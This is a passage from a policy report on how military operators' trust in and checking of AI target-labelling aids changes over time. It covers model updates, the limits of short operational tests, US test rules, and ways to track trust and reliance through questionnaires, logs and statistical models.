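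Smaller changes were easier to overlook. In one experiment, students were told at the start that the aid had been right 90% of the time. Its reliability then dropped to 30%, 50% or 70% for 40 classifications. Among students whose answers one model clearly fitted best, that model included no learning for 4% of those in the 30% condition, 26% in the 50% condition and 47% in the 70% condition. Even the smallest drop meant 12 errors instead of 4, and the students had feedback on each one.

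Differences in the questions asked may explain some of the conflict with the colour experiments. Strickland and colleagues asked for the probability of a correct answer, while Holland and colleagues asked whether people agreed that they could trust the aid. Someone can know that an aid now gets most answers right and still be reluctant to say they trust it. The students also had only one task. Strickland and colleagues suggest that busy operators may stop tracking an aid's performance, and that experienced ones may revise their view only after a notable event.

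Rittenberg and colleagues advise giving users an aid only once it is reliable enough. Their results suggest that a unit that receives a very poor first version may keep distrusting the aid after its developers fix it. But a unit that waits has no help from the aid in the meantime, and the 70% group shows that trust can grow in an aid that starts out far from perfect. An aid that worsens after a good start may be more dangerous, since operators have less reason to look for the change.

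### What operators carry over to a new version

When a new version keeps the old name and screen layout, an operator has no obvious reason to treat it as a different aid. The colour experiments were similar, because the aid seemed to stay the same while its reliability changed. A new name or interface would show the operator that the aid had changed, but not how. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, cite evidence that users often keep trusting an aid when an update has made it worse, and that when its explanations change, so do users' views of its accuracy and consistency. They also cite a finding that merely notifying users of an update can help repair trust after failures. Such a notice could raise trust just as easily when the update has made the aid worse.

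Solomon and colleagues compared text notices of an agent's updates with demonstrations of them. Participants watched a simulated agent collect coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava, and corrected its moves. After each of five rounds the agent changed, sometimes for the worse, and most participants could accept or reject the new version. One group saw only a text notice. The others watched the old and new versions side by side, on the same board as before, on a random board, or on the board where the two versions' scores differed most.

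Participants tended to assume that an update had helped, perhaps partly because their own corrections had prompted it. A crew has no such stake in an update, but a developer's announcement of a better version could raise similar hopes. Participants who saw the board with the largest difference were significantly better at telling whether the agent had improved or got worse, and their trust matched its abilities more closely.

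Release notes for the image classifier might correctly give its rise in accuracy from 80% to 90%, but an operator would learn nothing from that about the 60 new errors. The notes would be more useful if they described what the newly misclassified images had in common and which of the old weak spots she could now stop checking. Instructors could also show crews examples on which the two versions disagree. These would need to include both improvements and new errors, because a crew that saw only the errors would think the new version was worse.

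Crew training after an update has to change habits as well as knowledge. A crew member who reads that the new version mislabels some airliners may still skip checking airliner labels when she is busy, as she has for months. The experiments on complacency suggest that encountering some of those errors in training would change her checking more than a warning would. None of the update experiments described here tested this on serving military operators. Their participants were online workers and students who had used the aid for about an hour at most and risked no more than a small payment or course credit.

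### A 30-day target for new models

Armed forces may soon replace some aids much more often. In an AI strategy issued on 9 January 2026, the US Department of War (2026), also known as the Department of Defense, told its Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with vendors for the latest models to be available for use within 30 days of public release. The department will make this a "primary procurement criterion" for future models. By contrast, Microsoft took 18 months to make the language model GPT-4 available in its cloud for top-secret government work, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026).

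The strategy's 30-day target limits the delay after a model's release, but the time between versions depends on the vendors. The strategy does not report how often the armed forces update the systems they already use. The requirement covers publicly released models, so it may not affect a specialised radar classifier. But the strategy plans to use AI agents for decisions ranging from campaign planning to the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, so model changes could reach operators involved in lethal decisions.

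A fast process can also help operators by delivering a repair before a fault has done much harm, and the strategy calls for operators' feedback "within days not years". But the strategy also lists test and evaluation among the areas where policies that slow fielding must be removed. Future funding is to depend mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects the mission. Heavy use would look like success even if operators were accepting a new version's output in the cases where it had become worse.

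A military buyer usually cannot add a compatibility penalty to a commercial model's training, and switching vendors may change the pattern of errors completely. But before the switch, the buyer can run the old and new versions on the same recorded cases and count the errors that only the new version makes.

Frequent updates also leave operators little time to learn each version's weaknesses from experience. The imaginary radar aid that flagged nine hostile tracks in ten would miss one about every 20 shifts. If a new version arrived every month, the crew member would encounter about one miss per version. Even if she noticed it, she could not tell from a single case which kinds of track that version tends to miss.

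## Why short operational tests miss these changes

An operational test is meant to show how equipment will perform for "typical military users". The phrase comes from a US law quoted in *Should you Rely on That AI?*, a report on a 2021 workshop held by ARLIS, a University of Maryland research laboratory. Test crews can be typical in rank, training and skill, but not in their experience of a new aid, because nobody has yet used it in service.

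The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes how the US Air Force traditionally tests a system. A system that fails its operational test goes back to developmental testing, and one that passes goes into service. Testing is complete when the Air Force declares the system fully operational, sometimes several years later. The National Academies committee considers this sequence unsuitable for AI and wants testing to continue in service, because a deployed model is certain to meet conditions that its training data did not cover. Changes in the operators are a separate reason to keep testing, even if the aid's software and surroundings stay the same.

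### Errors too rare to appear

Suppose the air-defence aid goes through a two-week operational test with one shift a day. It labels 50 tracks a shift, or about 700 in all, and mislabels one track in 500. Because crews differ, the testers divide the shifts among 12 of them, so each crew sees about 60 labels.

The chance that a crew meets at least one error in 60 labels is

1 − (499/500)⁶⁰ ≈ 11%

Over all 720 labels, the chance that nobody meets an error is (499/500)⁷²⁰, or 24%. The testers could use fewer crews for longer:

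| Crews | Labels per crew | Chance that a given crew meets an error | Chance that no crew does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 60 | 11% | 24% |
| 3 | 240 | 38% | 24% |
| 1 | 720 | 76% | 24% |

With fewer crews, each crew gets more experience with the aid, but the testers learn less about how crews differ. The last column doesn't change, because it depends only on the total number of labels. The testers would need about 1,500 labels, or 25 crews with 60 each, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. They would still learn very little from one error about how operators respond to errors.

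A test without errors also makes the aid look better than it is. After 720 labels with no errors, testers can be 95% sure only that its error rate is below about one in 240.

Testers can insert wrong labels instead of waiting for real errors. One inserted error per crew would ensure that every crew encounters a failure, but it would also make the aid seem more than eight times as error-prone as it is. The larger problem is that the failure would come within the 60 labels a test crew sees. Under the checking rule described earlier, the crew member had reason to check every label until she had seen 199 correct ones, and the label she missed on the hundredth day came after she had seen thousands.

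Some declines in checking happen fast enough for a short test to catch, such as those in the laboratory flight simulation and among Anthropic's paid testers. A test crew might show a similar decline if the evaluators inserted a wrong label near the end of a busy shift. The evaluators would then learn something about attention within a shift, but not about the effect of several months' use.

### One first failure per operator

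Suppose 70% of new operators would catch the aid's first failure, but only 40% of operators who have used it for six months without noticing an error would do so. A tester cannot show this drop by measuring the same operators twice, because after the first failure they know the aid can fail and may check it more carefully, as the spacecraft students did. The tester therefore needs two groups, one that encounters the first failure early and one that encounters it late, and each operator provides only one yes-or-no result, whether they caught that failure.

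The standard formula for the number of people in each group is

n = [1.96 · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding a real difference. With rates of 70% and 40%, n is 42, so the tester needs 84 operators. If the members of a crew share one screen and catch or miss the error together, she needs 84 crews. A smaller drop, from 70% to 55%, would take about 163 in each group.

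With six crews in each of two groups, even the drop from 70% to 40% would reach statistical significance only about 4% of the time under Fisher's exact test, a common choice for small samples. The rest of the time, a report could truthfully state that the test found no significant difference due to experience.

More crews would not be enough by themselves, since half of them would also need six months with the aid before their failure came.

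### How crews behave during a test

A crew in an operational test is likely to watch the aid closely, because the system is new to them and they know the testers care about faults. The borrowed-car trial suggests how much this could mislead testers. If they had observed the first 20 Volvo drivers for only two weeks, they would have concluded that the steering aid made drivers more attentive, because the pattern reversed only in the second fortnight. However, the last nine drivers were distracted from the beginning, so not everyone starts out cautious.

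Being watched may also keep operators careful. Cameras alone evidently don't guarantee this, since they filmed the Volvo drivers throughout and Uber's operator on the night of the crash, but an evaluator standing behind a crew is harder to forget than a camera. ARLIS recommends using the software itself to record how people use it in the field, because this does not disturb the operator.

A test plan may also require the crew to use the aid, since leaving it off would waste expensive test time. Testers then cannot see whether operators would leave it switched on in service, a choice that F-16 pilots have with their collision-avoidance system. They can still observe some reliance, because the crew can decide how carefully to check each label. But if the testers have removed the radio traffic and paperwork of an ordinary shift so that the crew can concentrate on the new equipment, they have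 also removed the competing tasks that produce complacency.

Testers often survey operators as well. Surveys are frequently the only way to assess the workload, fatigue and frustration of using a system, according to the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) of the Pentagon's independent test office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). A questionnaire at the end of the invented test would record what people thought of the aid after 60 labels. In *Operational Testing of Systems with Autonomy*, Wojton, Porter and colleagues (2019) compare trust in machines with trust in soldiers, whose judgement others have had years to observe. They argue that people need evidence that a machine will generalise as a person does, rather than assuming it will.

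### A good aid that looks unwanted

A short test can also make operators seem more distrustful than they will be later. In the spacecraft experiment, trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover from one wrong one. If the same were true of the air-defence aid, a crew that saw an error in its last 20 labels would still have low trust when it answered the questionnaire. The chance of this is 4% for each crew, but 38% for at least one of 12 crews. A crew that stopped using the aid after the error would recover even more slowly, and the report would treat its opinion as that of a representative user.

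Chance could also decide a comparison between competing products. If two vendors entered identical aids in separate 12-crew tests, there would be a 36% chance that only one test contained an error. The buyer might then see a difference in trust and attribute it to the design. Inserting the same errors at the same points in both tests would prevent this, although an early failure could still lower trust in both aids when users would have regained that trust within a month.

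### What US rules ask testers to measure

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on 9 December 2024, sets out how to test AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It requires testers to assess how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions, including when the system leaves its expected range of performance. Testers must also consider whether there is confidence between user and system, and whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to protect the mission.

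These are sensible things to measure, but a crew could do well on all of them during a test and still stop checking the aid six months later. The item on confidence would even favour a complacent crew, because it covers whether users have confidence in the system and can interpret its decisions, but not how much confidence the aid deserves. The manual's measure of workload is how much work the system can handle, but the operator's own workload matters more for complacency.

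The manual leaves testers to define what makes a test adequate. Its example criteria concern the test data, such as how closely they resemble the data the model will process in operation. A tester could meet these criteria with crews who had used the aid for only an afternoon.

Testing can continue after a system enters service. The manual tells testers to support the evaluation of changes in effectiveness caused by model updates or by drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions move away from the training data. A programme manager must set criteria for further testing after fielding, and the test strategy must include a plan for monitoring changes to the system's design or environment. The examples include new sensors, new data and new threats. If crews gradually stopped checking while the sensors, data and threats stayed the same, none of the examples would prompt a new test. The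 lists are not exhaustive, so a programme manager could add a criterion about operators, but no listed measure requires anyone to track operators' trust or checking over time.

The manual also excludes generative AI (including language models) and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. It is due to be updated when test procedures for these methods mature. The manual's AI-specific procedures therefore don't cover the models most likely to arrive under the Pentagon's 30-day target, although the general policy on operational testing is broader.

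The manual still appears to be in force, but the evidence is indirect. In June 2026 the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* still listed the manual's parent policy, *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), with no replacement. DOT&E announced in March 2026 that it would overhaul its test policy, guidance and manuals, so the requirements may soon change.

### The test office since 2025

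DOT&E has far fewer people to apply these rules than when it wrote them. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its civilian staff to 30, with 15 military staff. His reason, quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), was that a review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons.

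The office lost a large part of its staff by each of the counts below, though they differ on its earlier size. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, while an official told DefenseScoop that there were 82 civilians. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists posts that add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026.

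The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025. The cuts don't account for the whole drop, because some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended. Oversight is thinnest for the fast-track programmes that the Pentagon calls the middle tier of acquisition. The office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 of them in February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

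The staff who assess individual programmes told GAO that they now had more programmes to cover, often in fields they did not know well, and that this raised the risk of undocumented shortfalls in fielded weapons. GAO did not identify any fielded weapon with such a shortfall. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), the research centre that published the work by Wojton and colleagues, also supports DOT&E and stores its test data. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* describes a notice that ended all of IDA's tasks for the office. The stoppage disrupted access to test data for about two months, and GAO asks whether the Pentagon should have its own repository. Comparing the same operators years apart would require records that remain available when the contractor changes.

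DOT&E might not have followed operators for months even if it had kept its staff. The manual had left out long-term trust before the cuts, and in December 2025 GAO reported that the Pentagon's policies for major and middle-tier programmes largely lacked repeated testing and user feedback. But the office is unlikely to take on longer tests while it struggles to cover the ones it already oversees.

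In 2026 DOT&E put its annual reports, which anyone could once read online, behind a login that requires a Defense Department identity card. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Military Times, 2026) cites an official's explanation that adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. That is a real concern because the reports list faults in weapons, but the restriction also makes it harder for outside researchers to find out how many crews tested an aid and for how long.

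### The case for short tests

A short test is good at finding large faults. If an aid mislabels one track in ten, a crew has a 99.8% chance of meeting an error within 60 labels. If a screen confuses one crew in four, a test with 12 crews has a 97% chance of revealing the problem. Developers can then fix these faults before hundreds of crews have to use the aid. A six-month trial would also find them, perhaps in the first fortnight, but crews would spend the remaining months practising on a defective aid.

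Longer tests also use ranges, equipment and crews that other tests need. DOT&E considers it infeasible to test every combat scenario live and relies partly on simulation to cover the rest. If the invented test ran for six months instead of two weeks, it would use about 13 times as many shifts, and other systems might go untested. Even a six-month test would probably not include a war or a crew that had used the aid for two years.

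Delaying an aid for longer testing can also lead to deaths. In the earlier radar calculation, an operator caught 82% of hostile tracks with an aid and 49% without it. A unit that waited six months for a fuller test would go without that gain, and even a crew that became somewhat complacent might do better with the aid than without it. Hegseth made the general argument in a November 2025 speech quoted by Military Times: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

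This argument is strongest when the enemy is already attacking and the aid's faults are easy to see. It is weaker for an aid whose rare errors could kill friendly aircrew, because the acquisition staff who accept the extra risk would not be in the aircraft. It also assumes that someone will notice if the aid performs worse in service than it did in testing.

Urgency justifies fielding an aid after a short test, but the evaluation should continue once the aid is in service. The manual and separate guidance from the Pentagon's AI office already provide for this. DOT&E plans to collect data from new systems' early use in the field and to build diagnostics into their software. If the diagnostics record only whether the aid's labels were right, they will show model drift but not complacency. To detect complacency, they would also have to record whether the operator opened the track's speed and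 height before accepting the label.

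## Measuring trust and reliance repeatedly

An operator experiences an aid's first failure only once, but testers can record how she uses the aid on every shift. If the software logs whether she opened a track's speed and height before accepting the aid's label, the measurement takes none of her time. Asking how much she trusts the aid interrupts her, and the question may remind her that the aid can be wrong. Testers can therefore log her actions continuously but have to keep questionnaires short or infrequent.

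### Questionnaires

The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), from the Institute for Defense Analyses, has nine statements that operators rate from 1 to 7. Four cover understanding, meaning whether the operator knows what the system should do, what it can do, its limits and how it carries out its tasks. The other five cover performance, meaning whether the system helps her reach her goals, works consistently, works as it should, gives information she is comfortable relying on, and rarely surprises her.

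Wojton, Porter and colleagues, who published the scale in 2020, tested it on military-affiliated and civilian samples. In both, the answers fell into those two groups, and TOAST scores predicted scores on related constructs. This suggests that TOAST measures an attitude, but not that it predicts what operators do.

Porter and Fealing (2022), in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, gave 294 people online the same trust questionnaire three times. Participants sorted pictures of bullets and empty casings, either by hand or with an aid called Helper that was right 90% or 60% of the time. They answered the questionnaire before training, after up to 60 single decisions, and again after up to 15 blocks. In each block, they had to choose Helper or manual sorting for four pictures at once. After the single decisions, scores fell for the 60% Helper but did not change significantly for the 90% one.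 After the blocks, they fell for both.

That second fall is hard to interpret. Participants may have disliked committing themselves for four pictures at a time, or they may have reacted to Helper's errors. Porter and Fealing suggest another round of single decisions to separate these explanations. Participants may also have tired of answering the same nine questions. A comparison group that answered them only at the end could show whether this happened.

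Porter and Fealing also found almost no correlation (−0.03) between final TOAST scores and reliance. But they measured reliance by how strongly a person's choices responded to the penalty for errors, which ranged from 1 to 100 points, not by how often the person used Helper. With at most 15 choices per person, that measure is also noisy, and noise pulls a correlation towards zero. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people with higher scores use an aid more.

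Researchers more often use an older scale, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000. It has 12 items, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am confident in the system". In George Mason University's database of scales, it meets only 46% of the guidelines for building a scale, partly because its creators did not define trust. It performed well in both studies in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025). Two groups of 270 people read descriptions of AI systems, such as a self-driving car, but did not use real ones. Scores were much higher for systems that worked well or treated the user fairly, and predicted whether people said they would use the system.

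The same researchers consider 12 items too many for frequent use and tested a three-item version, which predicted people's intentions in a similar way to the full scale. Many studies use a single question instead. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) warn in *Measurement of Trust in Automation* that results from homemade questions are hard to compare between studies, and recommend taking items from validated scales.

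The table assumes that each item takes five seconds and that half of the variation in answers to any one item is noise. Averaging more items cancels some of the noise, but each extra item helps less than the one before.

| Questionnaire | Items | Time | Share of variation in the score that is not noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single rating | 1 | 5 seconds | 50% |
| Short Jian scale | 3 | 15 seconds | 75% |
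| TOAST | 9 | 45 seconds | 80% (understanding), 83% (performance) |
| Full Jian scale | 12 | 60 seconds | 92% |

Even a single rating after each of 50 labels would take more than four minutes, while three items at the end of a shift would take 15 seconds.

Repetition can also make the answers less informative. By the tenth form, an operator may repeat last month's answers or tick the same number for every item. All nine TOAST statements favour the system, so answering all sixes looks like high trust. The first five items on the Jian scale express distrust, so an analyst can see that all sixes would be inconsistent. Porter and Fealing presented the TOAST statements in random order, which makes answering from habit a little harder.

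US Army researchers have shown that soldiers will answer such questionnaires repeatedly during exercises. In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) surveyed 11 members of a platoon before and after training on an armed drone, and again after platoon and company missions. The researchers thought general scales missed what matters in battle, so they also wrote their own questions, some comparing the machine with a "battle buddy". One of the four factors they extracted from the answers made little sense, and they concluded that the questionnaire might not measure trust clearly.

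The three events behind that analysis involved only 67 soldiers. Merritt and colleagues cite a study in which factor analysis found the correct structure 40% of the time with five people per question and 70% of the time with 20. Homemade surveys are still common in military testing, according to the Institute for Defense Analyses' Test Science Research Document Library. If testers rewrite a survey halfway through a year of measurements, they cannot tell a change in trust from a change in the questions. They could use the same short, established scale throughout and add questions about the mission separately.

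### Four measures from one log

A log can show what the operator did with each output. The invented log below covers ten labels from an exercise, so the testers know which labels were wrong.

| Label | Aid | Opened speed and height | Decision | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | yes | accepted | 9 |
| 2 | right | no | accepted | 3 |
| 3 | wrong | yes | overrode | 14 |
| 4 | right | no | accepted | 2 |
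| 5 | right | yes | accepted | 8 |
| 6 | wrong | no | accepted | 3 |
| 7 | right | yes | overrode | 20 |
| 8 | right | no | accepted | 3 |
| 9 | wrong | yes | overrode | 18 |
| 10 | right | yes | accepted | 7 |

- Acceptance when the aid is right is the share of correct labels she accepted: 6 of 7, or 86%.
- Acceptance when the aid is wrong is the share of wrong labels she accepted: 1 of 3, or 33%.
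- The share checked is the share of all labels for which she opened the speed and height before deciding: 6 of 10, or 60%.
- Time to override is the average time she took to reject a wrong label: 16 seconds, from 14 and 18.

The average time to override leaves out label 6 because she never rejected it. If she had missed label 9 as well, her average would have fallen to 14 seconds even though she had caught fewer errors. Analysts can avoid this distortion by using survival analysis, which counts a missed error as lasting at least as long as the track stayed on the screen.

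She accepted 7 of the 10 labels, which matches the aid's 70% reliability. By that comparison she is perfectly calibrated, although she accepted a wrong label and rejected a correct one.

A high acceptance rate is even less informative when the aid is good. Suppose an aid gets 980 of 1,000 labels right. One operator rejects the 20 wrong labels, while another checks nothing and rejects 20 at random. Both accept 98%, but the first lets no errors through and the second lets through 19 or 20. A third operator who accepts everything is only two points higher, at 100%. Their acceptance rates for the wrong labels alone differ far more, at 0%, about 98% and 100%.

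Unfortunately, that is also the measure with the least data. In the small log, one acceptance in three cases is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 91%. At 50 labels a shift and one error in 500, an operator meets an error about every ten shifts, and outside an exercise the testers may never learn that the label was wrong. Testers can calculate the share of labels checked without knowing which labels were correct, and they get 50 new observations every shift. But that share can fall for a good reason if the operator has learned which labels are safe to leave unchecked, so testers should calculate it separately for airliners, drones and other kinds of track.

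### What gaze can replace

If the raw data are always on the screen, the operator can check a label without clicking anything, and only an eye tracker would record the check. Some researchers hope that gaze could also replace trust questionnaires. Kohn and colleagues report that people tend to monitor an automated system less when they trust it more. They also cite Hergeth, who studied 35 drivers in a simulator for *Keep your scanners peeled* and considers gaze a more direct measure of trust than many other kinds of behaviour.

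*A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments and found that people who trusted the automation's performance more looked at it less often. Trust in how the automation worked, or in why its designers had built it, had no such link with gaze. Eye tracking might therefore substitute for other measures of trust in performance, but not of the other two kinds of trust.

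Even for that part, gaze would have to correlate very strongly with trust. If the two correlate at r, the typical error in estimating someone's trust from her gaze is √(1 − r²) times the error from guessing the group average. A correlation of −0.5 reduces the error by only 13%, and halving it takes a correlation of about −0.87. A correlation between people also doesn't show that one person will look less as her own trust grows.

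The direction of the link between trust and gaze depends on what people are looking at. In *Investigating shifts in driver attention and trust*, a simulator study with 34 participants, people with higher trust looked more at the displays inside the car, especially a tablet. A researcher who counted all looks at screens as monitoring would have wrongly concluded that people with higher trust monitored more.

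Other studies measure gaze transition entropy, which is how unpredictably the eyes move between displays. Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2026) found in *Gaze transition entropy and automation trust in a multitasking workspace* that people who trusted an aid's performance more moved their eyes more randomly. But Cui, Sato and colleagues (2024) found in *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation* that eye movements became less random when a manual tracking task needed more continuous attention. An operator whose gaze becomes less random may therefore trust the aid less, or another task may need more of her attention.

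Kohn and colleagues in effect describe gaze as a physical expression of checking. Testers can therefore use gaze to measure checking, which they need to know about anyway, and use the questionnaire to measure trust.

### When ratings and behaviour disagree

Ratings and logs will sometimes move in different directions, as trust and dependence did in some of the experiments on changing reliability. An operator's trust may have risen, but not yet enough for her to leave a label unchecked, or she may be checking less only because the radio is busier or standing orders have changed.

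To find out why an operator checks the aid less often, testers need to record workload, standing orders and software version with each measurement. If she checks less only on busy shifts, changing her opinion of the aid may do little good. If she also checks less on quiet shifts, and her trust has risen, showing her a few examples of the aid's errors might help.

### What a final rating leaves out

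*The More You Know* (Kraus, 2019) describes the German simulator experiments in which drivers' trust fell after a malfunction and soon recovered. A single rating at the end of the drive would have missed the fall. In 2017 Yang and colleagues proposed measuring the area under the trust curve, which uses every rating. The analyst multiplies the average of each pair of consecutive ratings by the time between them, then adds up the results. Dividing this sum by the total time gives the average trust.

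Three invented operators rate their trust from 1 to 7 when they start and after each of six months:

| Operator | Ratings | Final rating | Area | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 30 | 5.0 |
| B | 5, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 24 | 4.0 |
| C | 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 5 | 24 | 4.0 |

All three have the same final rating. The area distinguishes A from the other two, but it doesn't distinguish between B, whose trust collapsed in the first month, and C, who started out doubtful and slowly gained confidence. To see that difference, an analyst also needs the lowest rating and the recovery time. B's rating fell to 2 and took three months to recover. Monthly ratings would still miss a collapse that lasted only two weeks.

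### Fitting each operator and the average

Suppose half of a unit's operators go on checking 90% of labels while the other half drop to 30%. The average falls to 60%, which describes nobody. A mixed-effects model estimates the average trajectory and each operator's departure from it together:

y = (β₀ + u₀) + (β₁ + u₁) · t + e

Here y is an operator's trust rating at time t, β₀ is the average starting level and β₁ is the average change per month. The terms u₀ and u₁ are the amounts by which this operator's start and rate of change differ from the average, and e is noise. Checks either happen or don't, so for them the right-hand side without e predicts the log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is the chance that the operator checks a label. If the log-odds fall by 0.3 a month, an operator's chance of checking drops from 90% to about 60% in six months.

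The model does not take a few odd ratings at face value. In the simplest version, without change over time, its estimate of an operator's level is

w · (her own average) + (1 − w) · (group average), with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

where τ is the spread of true levels between operators, σ is the noise in one rating and n is the number of ratings she has given. Suppose τ and σ are both one point, the group averages 5 and she averages 3. After one rating the model puts her at 4.0, and after four ratings at 3.4. This guards against the problem that Williams and colleagues met, when models built for one person fitted the first session too closely.

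A straight line would hide a collapse like B's, so the model also needs terms for a noticed failure, the recovery after it, and each software update. Hours of use may be a better measure of time than months, as the borrowed-car trial suggested. Operators who share a screen influence one another, so the model needs a term for the crew too. A unit with 12 operators won't have enough data to estimate all these terms well.

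### Crews that rotate

Military units replace people continually, which can completely hide a decline in how often operators check the aid's labels. Suppose every operator checks 90% of labels in her first month and five percentage points less in each later month, and leaves after six months. If one-sixth of the unit changes every month, it always contains people at 90%, 85%, 80%, 75%, 70% and 65%. The unit's average stays at 77.5%, although every operator checks fewer labels each month. Testers can see the decline only if each operator keeps the same code number in the log from her first shift to her last.

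Departures also distort the results when they depend on how people use the aid. For example, 20 operators might all start at 90%. After six months, ten careful operators are still at 90% and ten careless ones have fallen to 50%, so the average for all 20 is 70%. The average of those who remain is 57% if eight of the careful operators have left to become instructors, but 83% if eight of the careless ones have left after a bad exercise.

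A mixed-effects model can use the incomplete records of people who leave. It works well if they leave for unrelated reasons, or for reasons that their earlier measurements already reflect. It gives misleading results if operators leave because their checking dropped sharply after their last measurement. Testers can reduce that risk by measuring each operator a final time before a posting elsewhere and recording why the person left. They can then recalculate the results assuming that the missing operators did much worse, to see whether the conclusion still holds.

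Porter and Fealing's experiment had this problem within a single sitting. Of the 419 people who began, 120 quit, and 63% of those who quit were in the groups that were told how Helper worked. The people who stayed in those groups may have been unusually patient, so comparing them with the other groups is risky.

An operator who switches the aid off leaves no entries in the log, because she has no labels to accept or check. If the most distrustful operators do this, the unit's acceptance rate rises. The record should therefore also include the hours each operator had the aid available but switched off.

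## How an evaluation in the field can follow operators over time

In 2024 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office advised testers to measure how much both new and experienced operators trust the system, plan tests for after fielding, and re-evaluate how well operators understand the system. Testers could follow the first recommendation with a single survey of a new crew and an experienced one. That would not show how anyone's trust had changed, because the experienced crew contains only the people who stayed, and they may have learned on an earlier version of the system.

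The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) builds on the office's advice. It warns that troops often become less engaged in their work as AI takes over tasks, and suggests evaluating both the system and its users after fielding. Testers should check whether operators can predict what the system will do, whether they know its limits, and whether their trust matches its performance in different conditions. They should also test training with representative troops rather than engineers, contractors or "golden" crews.

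The same guidebook recommends fielding in phases and setting thresholds that trigger an intervention, but these thresholds concern the system's performance, not how carefully operators check it. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, criticise military testing in general for concentrating on the technology and neglecting its integration with operators.

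The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), published later that year, recommends "post-acceptance testing" because testers often cannot test an autonomous system completely before deployment, and many of the most serious failures are very rare. Evaluators would monitor the fielded system through logs and user feedback, run realistic scenarios regularly, and have a "red team" try to make it fail. They could also assess operators' workload and adjust training. The guidebook excludes decision aids that do not physically act, so it applies only by analogy to an aid that just labels targets. It also gives no schedule for measuring operators.

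### Recording built into the aid

In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a report from the Institute for Defense Analyses, Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) propose that AI systems record data about themselves. People could not write down enough by hand, and two scenes that look identical to a person may differ in ways that affect the machine. The record should contain at least what the system received and what it did, and preferably the steps in between. Testers might record almost everything at first and less once they know what matters, as long as they can add variables after an update or an accident. Porter and colleagues want the military to require this recording from the start of development.

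They designed it mainly to explain the machine's decisions, so developers would have to add the operator's actions, such as enlarging an image.

These records would be useful to an enemy. Porter and colleagues warn that someone who could read them might partly reverse-engineer the system, while someone who could alter them might corrupt the data that developers use to train or evaluate it. The records of operators' actions would also show which kinds of target the crews no longer check. Evaluators could keep the full logs on the unit's classified network and export only counts for each coded operator, type of target and software version. Outside researchers could then check the calculations, but they could not review the judgements behind the counts.

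### Fielding with limited authority

In any field evaluation, operators start using an aid before anyone knows how a year with it will affect them. Porter and colleagues would reduce the risk by treating a dangerous system like a trainee doctor. Hospitals let new doctors do low-risk work under supervision, ask them what they would do in harder cases, and give them more freedom as they prove competent.

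A fighter aircraft that flies itself might therefore begin with reconnaissance only. During those flights it would also record what it would have done if allowed to attack. If the recorded decisions were good enough, the next step might be electronic attacks on equipment, with a person approving each one. The more dangerous functions would already exist but would not yet be approved for use.

This approach limits the harm that a complacent operator can do, though a wrong reconnaissance report can still lead to a later attack on the wrong vehicle. It could also mislead evaluators if they treat an operator's approval as proof that the system was right. Suppose the system proposes a wrong target 2% of the time. An operator who catches 90% of these errors correctly rejects 1.8% of all proposals. If she becomes complacent and catches only 25%, she correctly rejects 0.5%. The system would seem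 to make less than a third as many errors as before, and evaluators might respond by reducing supervision. They need someone else to check a sample of the decisions without seeing what the operator chose.

Porter and colleagues see the danger of complacency, so they want units to work with the system for a long period before a formal test. The recorder could save the data from that period. They also want to let operators choose whether to use the system in some test events. If a programme depends on human control for safety, they want it to demonstrate that operators can provide that control. They are very sceptical of programmes that add human oversight late to make up for a system's deficiencies.

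### A design for 15 units

Suppose an army is introducing an aid that finds vehicles in drone video and labels them military or civilian. The army has 15 units with eight operators each. Each operator has her own screen, sees about 50 labels a shift and works 15 shifts a month. The aid is wrong about one time in 500. These and all other figures for this design are invented.

The army introduces the aid in three groups of units, three months apart. The table shows how long each group has had the aid.

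| Units | Months 1–3 | Months 4–6 | Months 7–9 | Months 10–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0–3 months | 3–6 months | 6–9 months | 9–12 months |
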